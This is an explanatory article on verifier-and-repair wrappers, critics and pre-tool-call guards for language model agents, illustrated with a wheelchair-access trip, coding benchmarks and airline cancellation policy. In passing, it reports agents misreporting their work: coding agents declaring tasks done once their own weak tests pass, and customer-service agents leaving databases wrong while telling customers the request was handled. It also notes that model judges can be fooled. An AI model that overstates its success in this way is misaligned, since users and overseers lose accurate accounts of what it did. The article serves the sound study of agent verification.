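# Verifier-and-repair wrappers for language model agents and the constraints they fail to anticipate

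## What a verifier-and-repair wrapper is

A verifier-and-repair wrapper is software around a language model agent that checks the agent's work against a set of constraints, rejects work that fails a check, and triggers another attempt. An agent is a language model that acts through tools over several steps to complete a task. It might search for flights, edit files or make payments. A constraint is a condition that an acceptable action or result must meet, such as a spending limit or a test that a program has to pass. The verifier is the part of the wrapper that judges whether the work meets one or more constraints, and it can be an ordinary program or another model. The wrapper is one part of what engineers call the harness, which is all the software around the model, including its tools, prompts and control flow.

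An agent without a wrapper decides for itself when it has finished. In *VReAct*, a proposal for building verification into agents, Afoud and Wu (2026) point out that the common agent design gives a single model four jobs: choosing a strategy, choosing each action, formatting that action, and judging whether the result is good enough. No component outside the model can reject what it produces. A wrapper moves the judging into separate software.

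### The loop

The wrapper passes the user's request to the agent, and the agent makes an attempt. The verifier checks it. If every check passes, the wrapper accepts the work and stops. If any check fails, the wrapper sends the agent feedback about the failure and the agent tries again, until an attempt passes or the budget of attempts runs out. In pseudocode, with K for the constraints that the verifier checks and B for the budget:

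```
feedback = none
repeat up to B times:
    work     = agent(request, feedback)
    failures = every constraint in K that work breaks
    if failures is empty:
        return work as accepted
    feedback = report on failures
return "no acceptable result" and the last report
```

A repair is a new attempt made in response to a rejection, and it must pass the same checks as the first attempt. In the harness Ray and Goyal (2026) describe in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, these checks are external, and the model's own judgment that it has succeeded does not count.

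Afoud and Wu add conditions that a verification step must meet to be more than a suggestion. The verdict has to come from a component other than the one that did the work, and the controlling program has to enforce it. If the wrapper only passes the verdict to the agent as advice, the agent can ignore it. The budget also has to be finite, and when it runs out the system should decline and name the check that failed. If the wrapper instead returns its last failed attempt without comment, the user cannot tell that attempt from an accepted one.

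Budgets vary widely. *Profile-Then-Reason* (2026), a framework for agents that use tools, allows at most one repair per task. Ray and Goyal's main experiment allows four model calls, and *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024), an early travel-planning version of the loop, allows ten rounds.

The verifier can run on finished work or earlier. Checking finished work is enough for a draft itinerary, which can be revised, but it is too late once the agent has paid for a non-refundable room. For actions that can't be undone, designers use a guard, a verifier that runs before a tool call and can block it.

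### A trip that passes every check

Suppose a user asks an agent to arrange a three-day trip for two people for less than $1,500, and mentions that one of them uses a wheelchair. The wrapper's designers have written checks for dates, budget and room rules, but none for step-free access. The date check confirms that the bookings cover three consecutive days without overlapping. The budget check adds up the prices. The room check confirms that the room holds two people and that the stay meets the hotel's minimum number of nights.

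The agent's first itinerary costs $1,640. It fails the budget check, and the wrapper sends back the total and the limit. The agent switches to a cheaper hotel, bringing the total to $1,420. All the checks now pass, so the wrapper accepts the trip and logs the change as an improvement. But the cheaper hotel has four steps up to its entrance and no ramp. If the first hotel had level access, the repair has replaced an itinerary that was too expensive with one that a traveller cannot use.

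The trip can also go wrong at points other than the hotel entrance. *OPENPATH* (2026), an agent system for planning urban trips, requires wheelchair access on every leg of a journey with several stops. A plan that ignores access cannot be relied on to meet that requirement by chance. When OPENPATH compared standard and accessible routes across New York City, travellers limited to accessible routes reached 53.3% fewer jobs on average within the same 45-minute travel-cost budget.

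### Constraints that apply and constraints that the verifier checks

Let C be the set of all constraints that apply to a task, and let K be the subset of C that the verifier actually checks. Coverage is the share of the first set that falls in the second:

coverage = |K| / |C|

For the trip, C contains dates, budget, room rules and step-free access, and K contains the first three, so coverage is 3/4. This number depends on how finely the constraints are divided. If step-free access is split into the hotel entrance, the bathroom, the station and the museum, coverage for the same verifier is 3/7. The ratio also gives every constraint equal weight, although being unable to enter the hotel is a bigger problem than being $20 over budget.

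A larger difficulty is that nobody has a complete list of C. The system in *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) builds an explicit list by breaking a task's instructions into separately testable requirements, including things the agent must leave unchanged and side effects it must avoid. It labels each requirement as covered, partially observable or unverifiable, and records the ones it cannot check as gaps. This makes coverage measurable, but only over the requirements the system extracted. A requirement it missed would appear neither as covered nor as a gap.

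A verifier makes a false acceptance when it accepts work that breaks a constraint in C, and a false rejection when it rejects work that meets every constraint in C.

If every check in K is perfect, the verifier passes work exactly when the work meets all of K. False rejections cannot happen, because work that meets all of C also meets all of K. But a false acceptance still happens whenever work meets all of K and breaks something in C that lies outside K, as happened with the hotel.

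### Faulty checks and missing checks

A wrong verdict can come from an error in an existing check or from a missing check. The table shows how each could happen in the trip example.

| | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty check | The budget check leaves out a city tax and passes a trip that costs too much | The budget check counts a deposit twice and rejects a trip within the limit |
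| Missing check | The hotel with four steps passes | Does not occur, since an absent check rejects nothing |

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for verifiers that agents write, documents faulty checks of both sorts. In a banking task, the model GPT-6 Astra wrote a verifier whose list of permitted tools omitted a harmless read-only query that the task allowed, so the verifier rejected all nine valid solutions in the test set. The rule about tools corresponded to nothing in C, so it added no coverage and only produced false rejections. Terminal-Bench, an existing benchmark of command-line tasks, had the opposite fault. Yin and colleagues had to drop 35 of its tasks because the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

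An engineer can find faults like these by running the check on work already known to be right or wrong. A missing check is harder to notice because it leaves no trace in the log. The log shows the same three passes for the hotel with steps as it would for a hotel with a ramp. Making the existing checks more rigorous does not help. As Afoud and Wu observe, a deterministic check gives the same answer every time, but it will pass any work that is wrong in a way its rule does not express. Since no check fails, the agent receives no feedback and repair never starts.

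One partial remedy is to record the violations a verifier observed separately from the gaps in what it covered. *VERAS* (2026), a system in which a coding agent solves operations research problems, does this. A reader can then at least tell whether the verifier found no violation or never checked for one.

### Five ways a constraint can be unanticipated

Designers sometimes leave a constraint out knowingly. *ATLAS* (2025), a travel planner built from several cooperating agents, has a component that lists the constraints for each trip. This component is prompted to omit anything it cannot formulate explicitly from the request and its context, such as whether the schedule is practical enough for the user to carry out. In other cases, the designers did not foresee the constraint, or foresaw it in a form that does not fit the task. This can happen in five ways, and a single constraint may fall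 under more than one.

**The constraint is of a new type.** The trip verifier has concepts for dates, money and rooms but not for physical access, so its existing rules can't express "the entrance has no steps", whatever their settings. Someone has to add the concept, a source of data for it and a rule that uses it.

**Some constraints combine known concepts in a new way.** A user might ask to spend no more than half the budget before the last day. The verifier already handles dates and prices but has no rule that joins them. Afoud and Wu describe a similar case from their own experiment, in which an agent had to answer a question about explorers by solving four linked subtasks. The third subtask asked who explored the east coast of "the region" returned by the second, but the second had returned a person. The agent answered James Cook. Each answer passed its checks because it was non-empty,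 of the expected type and present in a retrieved text. The verifier checked types only within each step, so it missed the mismatch. A rule comparing the type that one step produced with the type that the next step needed would have caught it.

**The constraint is implied and never stated.** The user mentioned a wheelchair but did not ask for a step-free hotel. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) is an evaluation of requirements that users expect but don't state, and accessibility is one of its four categories. In one example, a user with impaired vision wants help setting up video calls with a grandmother, which requires larger fonts, high contrast and voice guidance as well as a working call. A verifier can miss an implied constraint even when it has a suitable check. In *UserBench* (2025), a simulated travel-planning environment, a user who wants direct flights may say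 only that their schedule is tight and that they prefer to spend little time in transit. A direct-flight check triggered by the word "direct" would not run.

**The constraint depends on evidence that the verifier does not receive.** Suppose the designers do add a rule for step-free access, but the verifier receives only each hotel's name, price and room type. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Heo and colleagues, 2026) gives an everyday example, in which an agent has to split last night's dinner bill among those who attended. The agent confirms the amount and the guest list on the invitation, but misses a message in which one guest cancelled. Both checks are correct about the evidence they use.

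There is an exact condition for when a verifier has enough evidence, which *Collective Counterfactual Planning* (2026) states for teams whose members each have a partial view of a situation. Write P(x) for what the verifier receives about a situation x. The verifier can decide a constraint c only if, for any two possible situations x and y:

if P(x) = P(y), then x meets c exactly when y meets c

Two hotels with the same price and room type, one with a ramp and one with steps, can have records that are identical except for their names. If the verifier can't learn anything about the entrance from the name, no rule written over those records can separate them. The constraint stays outside K in practice until the verifier gets better data.

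**The constraint changes during the task.** After seeing a draft, the user may add that the second traveller has hurt a knee and cannot walk far. The agent may also discover constraints only as it works. *DeepPlanning* (2026), a benchmark for long planning tasks, includes such cases, like an attraction that turns out to be closed that day. A verifier that compiles K once from the opening request will keep checking the old list. Test sets can hide this weakness. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025) notes that travel benchmarks typically define the user's preferences and constraints in advance, even when a simulated user reveals them one step at a time.

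### An external verifier and a model that reconsiders its own answer

Asking a model to look again at its own output is a simpler procedure that closely resembles the wrapper's loop. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) study this as intrinsic self-correction, in which the same model answers, criticises and revises without tools, answer keys or human feedback. In the shortest version, the model sees the question and its first answer again and writes a new answer. No outside component decides whether the new answer is better.

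How well this works depends on the task. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) reported that the models of that time struggled to fix their reasoning without external feedback. Stav and colleagues, testing later models, found the most consistent gains where an answer is easy to check against explicit conditions. On logic puzzles of that kind, revision spoiled a correct answer in at most 2.1% of cases, but on broader reasoning and knowledge questions the figure reached 13.25% for one model. Adding up hotel prices resembles the puzzles, so a model may well catch its own mistake there. The outlook is worse for longer work. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, found that coding agents declare a request done once the tests they wrote themselves pass, even when those tests miss a mistake.

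A critic, which falls between self-correction and a fixed program, is a separate model that reviews the agent's work and returns findings. Critics vary in how separate they are, and *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) distinguishes a reviewer in the same conversation from one that starts with a fresh context and from a different model altogether. A fresh context may help because models often fail to correct errors in their own output that they do correct when the same text is presented as someone else's, according to research cited in *Cross-Context Review* (2026). Using a different model adds only some independence. In an analysis cited in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, pairs of models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

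Making a verifier external does not improve its coverage. In the trip example, the budget check is external and binding, but the wrapper still accepts the hotel with steps. A model that rereads the whole request is not limited to a fixed list of checks, so it might detect the remark about the wheelchair. But it may also miss the remark, and even if it does not, the agent can still book the hotel unless another component enforces the model's conclusion.

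## Checks on finished work and what they gain

A wrapper can check an itinerary or program after the agent has finished it. Two groups of experiments measure the benefit. Travel-planning studies from 2024 used small programs as verifiers, each checking one rule. In an October 2026 comparison of coding agents, the verifier with the best ratio of gain to cost was a second model that ran its own tests.

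### LLM-Modulo

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) introduced the design for planning tasks in *Position*, calling it LLM-Modulo. They argued that the language models of the time could neither plan reliably nor check plans, but were good at suggesting candidates. On standard planning problems, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal. Asking GPT-4 to criticise its own work did not help. In a test of colouring linked points so that no two neighbours matched, it failed to recognise correct colourings it had found and replaced them with wrong ones. Stav and colleagues found that newer models are better at checking such puzzles. An external program still offers a guarantee that a model's judgement of its own work does not.

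LLM-Modulo follows the usual loop of attempt, check and repair, using a bank of external verifiers that each check one aspect of the plan. A controller combines the problems they find into a single new prompt. Kambhampati and colleagues call all these verifiers critics, but the ones that check correctness are programs or simulators, not reviewing models. These hard checks cover matters such as timing and resources. Soft checks cover style and preferences, and a language model may perform them. The system returns a plan only after it passes all the hard checks. The framework uses checks instead of a formal solver partly because a solver accepts only problems that its own language can express.

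The design is sound as long as its hard checks are, meaning that every plan it returns meets the constraints those checks test. It is not complete, because a valid plan may exist that the model never proposes. The difference shows in an experiment by Kambhampati and colleagues that used VAL, a program that tests a plan against a formal model of the available actions. Within 15 rounds of feedback, the language model solved 82% of problems in Blocks World, a block-stacking domain. When the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects, it solved only about 10%. Disguised names don't affect VAL's checks, but the model proposed few plausible plans.

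Kambhampati and colleagues compare a passing verdict to the "no objection" certificates used in space mission planning, where each reviewer clears a plan only from their own perspective.

### The travel-planning version

The best-known test of LLM-Modulo uses *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 1,225 requests, such as a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach for one person with $1,400. A script checks each plan against up to 13 constraints. Eight are commonsense constraints that the user does not state, such as keeping each day's activities in that day's city, never repeating a restaurant, and respecting a room's minimum number of nights. The other five, called hard constraints, are budget, room rules, room type, cuisine and transport. The final pass rate is the share of plans that meet every applicable constraint.

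*Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* turned the script's constraints into checks and added a check on format. It ran the loop on 180 requests, with a limit of ten iterations, and accepted a plan only if it passed every check. The prompt already contained the relevant flights, hotels and restaurants, so the model did not have to search for them. Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with newer models in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*.

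| Model | Final pass rate without the checks | Final pass rate with the checks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4.4% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.8% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 23.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4% | 25.0% |

All five models are at least two years old, so the absolute rates are out of date, but the source of the gain is still instructive. Without the checks, GPT-4-Turbo's plans met 84.9% of the individual commonsense constraints and 51.9% of the hard ones, but a plan fails if it breaks even one. The checks identify the broken constraints, so the model can fix a plan that is nearly right.

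Gundawar and colleagues give an example of the feedback. GPT-4o-mini chose a "Cozy Brooklyn Room" for a trip to Myrtle Beach. The checks rejected the plan because it broke the room's minimum-nights rule and because the breakfast on the third day was invalid or missing from the data. They did not flag a Brooklyn room in Myrtle Beach, presumably because the benchmark's database lists it there. The checks compare a plan with the database, so they miss any mistake in the database itself.

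With the wrapper, GPT-4-Turbo produced acceptable plans for 37 of 180 requests, up from 8. The other 143 requests still ended without one. The wrapper also identifies which plans are acceptable, a benefit the pass rate doesn't measure. Without the checks, the user can't tell the 8 good plans from the 172 bad ones.

Gains were also large in simpler scheduling tasks. In one, the system had to find a meeting time, and the only checks were on the answer's format and whether the proposed time clashed with anyone's calendar. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 56.1% to 83.3%.

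### Grading with the same list of constraints

Gundawar and colleagues state that they used the benchmark's own evaluation code as the checks, so the verifier and the grader apply the same constraints. In the notation used earlier, the benchmark treats K as if it were C. Every plan the verifier accepts therefore gets full marks, and the results cannot show a false acceptance even if the plan is useless to the traveller.

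The gains are still not trivial, because the model had to use the feedback to produce a plan that met all the constraints together, and it often failed. But the experiment can only measure improvement on constraints that were already on the list. None of the 13 concerns step-free access, so a plan with the inaccessible hotel could receive full marks. Gundawar and colleagues write in their abstract that every output is "guaranteed correct", but later write, more accurately, that the critics deem every solution correct.

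The same limit applies to the human score of 100% that both studies quote for comparison. Xie and colleagues paid graduate students to write reference plans and accepted a plan only if it met all the constraints in the evaluation script.

One part of the earlier study hints at what happens to unchecked constraints. The researchers ran GPT-3.5-Turbo with only some of the checks switched on and scored the results on all the constraints. The table converts their percentages into numbers of plans out of 180.

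| Checks switched on | Plans that met all commonsense constraints | Plans that met all hard constraints | Plans that met everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Commonsense only | 30 | 9 | 5 |
| Hard only | 8 | 10 | 3 |
| All | 24 | 12 | 9 |

With only the commonsense checks on, the number of plans that met the commonsense constraints rose from 7 to 30. A wrapper with those checks would accept all 30, but only 5 of them met every constraint. The other 25 broke the budget or another hard constraint. With only the hard checks on, the number of plans that met the commonsense constraints rose only from 7 to 8. Repair improved compliance with the constraints it had feedback about and did little for the rest.

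This is weak evidence about unanticipated constraints, because it comes from one old model and small numbers, and the researchers knew about the constraints they switched off. Still, it is the only part of the study in which the grader checks more constraints than the verifier does.

### Four places to add verification to a coding agent

Coding benchmarks usually avoid this circularity by hiding the grading tests from both the agent and the wrapper, so the wrapper has to judge the work by other means.

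*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 designs in this setting. The researchers tested seven coding models from five Chinese developers on 31 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and about 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software issues, with unit tests that decide whether a fix is correct. The researchers chose tasks of mixed difficulty, so the scores do not represent the full benchmarks. Without added verification, the models solved an average of 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench tasks.

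They sorted the designs into four layers according to when verification happens and who does it.

In the earliest layer, the harness gives the agent initial instructions to run its work as a user would, read the output and fix what is wrong.

Reminders give similar advice during the work, either after each edit or every third turn, up to four times. In runs without added verification, agents rarely checked their work as they went, with a recognisable check following 6.2% to 13.6% of editing turns, depending on the model.

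Completion gates act when the agent tries to stop. Some prompt it to inspect or test its changes. Others reject the work with a message that automated verification found the task incomplete, even though no verification took place. These gates send the message whether the work is right or wrong, then accept the agent's next attempt to finish.

In the last layer, independent review, a critic examines the work before the harness accepts it. The critic, always the low-cost model Qwen3.7-Plus, starts with a fresh context and receives the task and the agent's changes. In half the designs, it also receives the full record of what the agent did. It can run the work in the agent's environment but is not permitted to change it. If the critic objects, the agent revises the work, and in the standard design the harness accepts the revision without a second review.

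Only independent review has a verifier separate from the agent. For each layer, the table gives the range of average gains across designs, in percentage points, and the cost as a multiple of running the agent alone.

| Layer | Gain on Terminal-Bench | Cost | Gain on SWE-bench Verified | Cost | Largest loss for any one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions | +1.2 to +3.3 | 1.03–1.08× | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93–0.94× | −8.3 |
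| Reminders | +3.5 to +5.4 | 0.90–1.12× | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85–0.89× | −4.6 |
| Completion gates | +0.7 to +6.0 | 1.60–1.76× for gates that reject | −0.5 to +6.2 | 1.48–1.56× for gates that reject | −10.7 |
| Independent review | +5.9 to +9.5 | 1.13–1.25× | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00–1.04× | −3.4 |

Independent review had the largest average gain on both benchmarks, although it beat the best gate on SWE-bench Verified by only 0.4 points. The two methods differ more clearly in cost. When a gate rejects the work, the main agent has to do much more work, while a review adds a cheap critic model and sends the agent back only when the critic finds a problem.

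The best of the gates that reject everything raised scores by about 6 points on each benchmark. Its message contained no information about the work, so the gain must come from the extra effort the message prompts. After such a rejection, the median agent took 12 to 19 more steps, compared with 4 to 6 after a request to inspect its changes. Some of the benefit of any verifier-and-repair wrapper may therefore come from having another attempt, whatever the verifier finds. An experiment that compares a wrapper only with a single unassisted attempt cannot separate this benefit from the verifier's contribution.

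### Models that got worse

Some models lost accuracy in ways the averages don't show. DeepSeek V4-Flash lost 10.7 points on Terminal-Bench with a gate that asked it to run and check its work, and DeepSeek V4-Pro lost 9.2 on SWE-bench Verified with a gate that asked it to inspect its changes. Kimi-K2.7-Code lost accuracy on Terminal-Bench with six of the eight gates. It also lost 8.3 points there when the initial instructions came in the user's message.

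Independent review was safer, but it still lowered some scores. On SWE-bench Verified, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Flash each lost 3.4 points with one of the four review designs. Much of the average gain on that benchmark came from one model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, which gained between 13.8 and 20.7 points. The average gain was 3.9 to 6.6 points across all seven models, and 1.9 to 4.8 points without Kimi-K2.7-Code.

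Small differences between models deserve little weight. With around 30 tasks and three trials of each, one extra success raises a model's score by about one point.

More checking can break correct work, because running a test can change what it tests. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent had to set up a server that publishes the contents of two code branches. After Kimi-K2.7-Code finished, a gate prompted it to recheck its work. It tested the server by publishing test content to both branches, left that content in place and failed the task. It had passed without the gate. Zhang and colleagues reduce this risk in independent review by confining the critic's experiments to a temporary folder.

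Repeating the review helped on average, with diminishing returns. On Terminal-Bench, one round by one critic gave 62.7% accuracy, two rounds 65.6% and four rounds 66.1%. Four critics working separately in a single round reached 65.8% and cost 19% less in total than four rounds, because the agent received all the objections together and revised once. The effect of a second round again differed by model, raising Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowering Kimi-K2.7-Code from 60.7% to 58.3%.

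### How rule programs and critics differ

The travel-planning checks and Zhang and colleagues' critic are two very different kinds of verifier.

| | Rule program | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| What it can check | Constraints that someone has written as code | Requirements it infers from the task and can test or judge |
| What it needs | Work in a fixed format and data for each rule | The task, the work and, ideally, a place to run it |
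| Consistency | The same verdict each time on the same input | The verdict can change from run to run |
| Common errors | Rejects good work in an unexpected form, and accepts faults that no rule covers | Accepts work that looks right, and sometimes rejects good work |

The best figures on these errors come from the related field of training models with automatic rewards, where a verifier decides which answers earn a reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such verifiers. Rule-based programs that compare a mathematical answer with an answer key rarely accept a wrong answer, but on average they reject between 7% and 14% of correct ones, often because of notation or formatting. In one study on a standard set of maths problems, a rule-based program had a false rejection rate of 10.4% and no false acceptances. A language model judging the same material had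 a false rejection rate of 16.2% and a false acceptance rate of 33.6%.

These rates do not apply directly to wrappers. The rule programs had an answer key, which a wrapper checking a new itinerary or program normally lacks. Most of the model judges in the survey also read an answer without running anything. Zhang and colleagues report how many tasks the agents eventually solved, which cannot be used to work out how often their critic's objections were justified.

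Rules can be too strict even when the code works as intended. *Planning with Multi-Constraints via Collaborative Language Agents* (2024) points out that TravelPlanner fails a trip that repeats a restaurant or includes a meal at an airport. Many travellers would be happy with either. Gundawar and colleagues found a similar fault in the calendar benchmark, whose grader accepted only one meeting time per problem, although some problems had several correct ones. They had to rewrite the grader to accept the others.

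Unit tests are also rule programs, but they tend to err towards false acceptance because a test only covers the cases its author thought of. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a SWE-bench task about a function that fits curves to data with missing values. The test covers only the case in which both the x and y values are missing, so an incorrect fix passes.

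Estimates of how common this is have grown as researchers have searched more thoroughly. *UTBoost* (2025) used a language model to write extra tests and found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose existing tests were insufficient. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) targeted code that the existing tests did not reach and generated plausible but wrong fixes to see whether the tests would reject them. It strengthened the tests for 50.2% of the 500 tasks. With the stronger tests, about one in five of the top 30 agents' fixes that had passed the original tests turned out to be wrong, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

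Gupta and Joshi conclude that a verifier's tendency to accept incorrect work or reject correct work depends on what it checks and who built it, rather than on whether it is a program or a model. In one study they cite, for example, a language model wrote tests to repair weak test suites that accepted incorrect solutions, but 61.9% of the tests it wrote were defective and rejected the correct solution.

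Critics can also be fooled, and some model judges have approved an answer consisting of a single colon. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that model verifiers for maths judged a fixed set of answers more accurately than rule-based ones but were easier to exploit during training. Adding more judges has limited benefit because different models tend to make the same mistakes. According to one estimate in Gupta and Joshi's survey, nine leading models acting as judges provide about as much information as two independent votes.

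A review can also fail to happen without anyone noticing. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system that sends a coding agent's finished work to a model from another provider. In a pilot of 20 paired cases, the reviewer found material problems. But a test showed that the system could count a review as completed even if it had been cancelled during shutdown. A wrapper that relies on a critic therefore needs to confirm that the critic received all the work, that its process ended normally and that it returned a usable verdict.

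### How a critic can find a requirement nobody encoded

Zhang and colleagues' critic writes its own list of constraints for each task, whereas a rule program's list is fixed when someone writes it. The critic is instructed to break the task into weighted requirements and to ask where a solution that looks right could still be wrong. It must then test each requirement by running the work, and calculate the expected answer independently instead of reusing the agent's method. If it cannot run a decisive test, it must report the requirement as unverified.

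One Terminal-Bench task required a search pattern that finds dates in log lines containing an IP address. MiniMax-M2.5 wrote a pattern that worked only when the address came before the date. Its tests relied on the same order, and in its unassisted run all 39 final tests passed although the pattern was wrong. When the critic tried a line with the date first, the pattern found nothing. After seeing this counterexample, the agent corrected the pattern and passed the hidden test.

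Another task required the agent to rewrite an old COBOL program in Python so that it behaved identically. Qwen3.7-Max's version matched the original on the transactions the model tried. The critic then tested a payment larger than the account balance. The Python version wrote a minus sign that the COBOL version leaves out, and the extra character broke the record format. Nobody had programmed the wrapper to check for minus signs, but the critic could find the fault because it could run both programs and compare the results.

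An agent that checks its own work can run tests too, but it tends to test what it was already considering. On a typesetting task, Kimi-K2.7-Code confirmed that the document compiled without warnings but overlooked the rule about which words it could replace. On a database task, DeepSeek V4-Flash confirmed that its faster query returned the right output, but the query did not reach the required speed. In both cases, the task stated the constraint that the agent's checks did not cover.

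In the wheelchair example, a critic of this kind might add step-free access to its list but have no data about the hotel entrance. It could then at best report the requirement as unverified, and the wrapper would have to treat that as a reason not to book.

Finding a fault also does not ensure that the agent fixes it. On a task about cancelling several jobs at once, the critic correctly found that the jobs did not finish cleaning up, but the agent ran out of its 45 minutes before it completed a repair.

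### Why these benchmarks cannot isolate unanticipated constraints

Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified record whether the work passed the hidden tests, but not whether a failed test concerned a constraint the wrapper's designers had anticipated. The gains from independent review therefore do not show that critics catch unanticipated constraints, since a gain of 9.5 points could come entirely from fixing ordinary bugs.

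The two successful reviews show how hard it is to tell afterwards whether a constraint was anticipated. The order of the date and the address followed from the wording of the task, which asked only that both appear on the line. The COBOL fault looks more like an unanticipated constraint, but the critic's instructions list boundary inputs as a common blind spot. The designers had therefore anticipated this type of fault, though not the minus sign itself.

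The hidden tests are also incomplete, as Yu and colleagues found for SWE-bench Verified. If a review leads to a fix that passes the tests but breaks something they do not cover, the benchmark counts the fix as a gain. It also gives the critic no credit for correctly objecting to a fault that the tests miss.

Zhang and colleagues ran one experiment without an automatic grader. They asked agents to build 18 visual or interactive products, such as games and charts, and had people compare the results with those of the same model working alone, without knowing which was which. Products built with independent review won more comparisons than they lost, by a margin of 13.2 to 23.8 percentage points depending on the design. Most of this came from Qwen3.8-Max, whose margin was between 71 and 92 points, while the other six models averaged between about 4 and 13 points. Human raters can mark down a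 product for a fault that no script would detect, but these raters only chose the better product overall, so it is unclear from their choices whether the critic had caught a requirement that nobody had planned for.

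## Checks before each tool call

A guard has to stop a forbidden refund or deletion before the tool runs, because the action may be impossible to reverse. Researchers often test guards on τ-bench or its successor τ²-bench, where an agent handles customer-service requests under a company's written policy. Another model simulates the customer, and the agent's tools read and change a database of orders or bookings. The benchmarks grade each run mainly on whether the database ends up in the correct state.

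In the airline tasks, the tools carry out actions that the policy forbids. A cancellation tool may cancel a reservation after checking only that it exists, even if the customer has no right to cancel. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) reports that 78% of GPT-4o-mini's failures on these tasks left the database wrong without any tool returning an error. The log then contains no error to prompt a repair, and the agent may tell the customer that the request was handled correctly. The retail tools already reject many forbidden calls, so in a small test guards duplicated those checks and brought no gain.

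### One cancellation, from the policy to a verdict

Under the airline policy, the agent can't cancel a booking if the customer has already flown any part of it. Otherwise, it may cancel only if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is in business class, or travel insurance covers the reason. As with any change to the database, the agent must first list the details and get an explicit "yes". The core of the rule in logical form is:

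```
allowed ⇔ confirmed
          ∧ ¬flown
          ∧ ( hours_since_booking ≤ 24
              ∨ cancelled_by_airline
              ∨ cabin = business
              ∨ (insured ∧ reason_covered) )
```

The symbol ⇔ means "exactly when", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not".

Suppose a customer booked an economy ticket three days ago without insurance and wants to cancel because her plans have changed. The agent proposes a call to the cancellation tool with her reservation number. The guard looks up the booking and finds that it is 72 hours old, in economy and uninsured, and that the flight is still running. All four conditions in the brackets are false, so the guard blocks the call and returns the reason. If she had insurance that covered a change of plans, the last condition would be true and the guard would permit the call, provided she had confirmed it.

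The guard gets the reservation number from the call itself and the booking time, cabin and insurance from the database, but the customer's reason and confirmation are only in the conversation. A guard that relies on the conversation for everything is easy to mislead. In one benchmark task, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. Reddy and colleagues wrote a guard by hand that checks the database instead. Agents handled the task correctly in 16 out of 16 runs with that guard, and in at most one of 16 without it.

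### Guard code compiled from the policy

Writing guards by hand takes time, and a policy may be many pages long. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to compile the policy into code called ToolGuards.

First, a model attaches each rule in the policy to the tools it governs. The cancellation tool, for example, gets the rules on timing, insurance and confirmation. The model splits compound rules into smaller ones and sets aside any rules that a guard could not check, with an explanation for a human reviewer. It also writes example requests that comply with each rule and others that break it.

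A second stage turns those examples into tests and writes a function for each rule, revising the code until it passes them or the attempts run out. During a conversation, just before the agent calls a tool, that tool's guard runs all of its functions, and the call goes ahead only if every function allows it. The functions can use the call's arguments, the chat history and the results of read-only tools.

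The tests come from a model's reading of the policy, so code can pass them and still enforce the wrong rule. Zwerdling and colleagues therefore wrote 61 more tests by hand. The best code generator passed an average of 82% of these when given a hand-made list of rules for each tool, and 75% when given the automatic list.

They then ran agents on the 22 of the 50 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. The guards raised the success rate on a single attempt from 45.0% to 68.5%, and the chance of succeeding on all ten attempts from 22.7% to 50.0%. Showing the agent the policy again before each action raised the ten-attempt figure only to 27.3%, so the guards did more than remind the agent of the policy. But a guard that blocked nearly everything could also do well on these tasks, so the results can't be used to tell whether the guards block too much.

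### Rules as logic, checked by a solver

An SMT solver is a program that takes a set of logical formulas and determines whether any choice of values makes them all true. *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) uses one called Z3 as a guard.

Before deployment, a person working with a language model translates the policy into formulas. For each tool, an expert lists the variables the wrapper needs. When the agent proposes a call, GPT-4o extracts values for those variables from the conversation and the call's arguments. The wrapper adds these values to the formulas, along with the statement that the call is allowed, and runs the Z3 solver. If a solution exists, the call goes ahead. Otherwise, the wrapper blocks it and sends the agent the statements that conflict.

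Z3's reasoning is exact, but its verdict is only as good as the formulas and the extracted facts. When Winston and colleagues asked a model to write the formulas directly, it produced invalid code. Repeated corrections gave valid code that left out many rules. A commercial tool from Amazon did better, covering about 95% of the policy according to a language model judge, but it encoded the 24-hour rule in one direction only:

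```
hours_since_booking ≤ 24 → allowed
```

This formula permits cancellation within 24 hours but does not forbid it later. For a 72-hour-old booking, the left side is false, so the formula holds whether `allowed` is true or false. Z3 can then set `allowed` to true, and the forbidden cancellation goes through. A coverage count based only on whether each rule appears in the code would include this one. Winston and colleagues repaired such formulas by hand.

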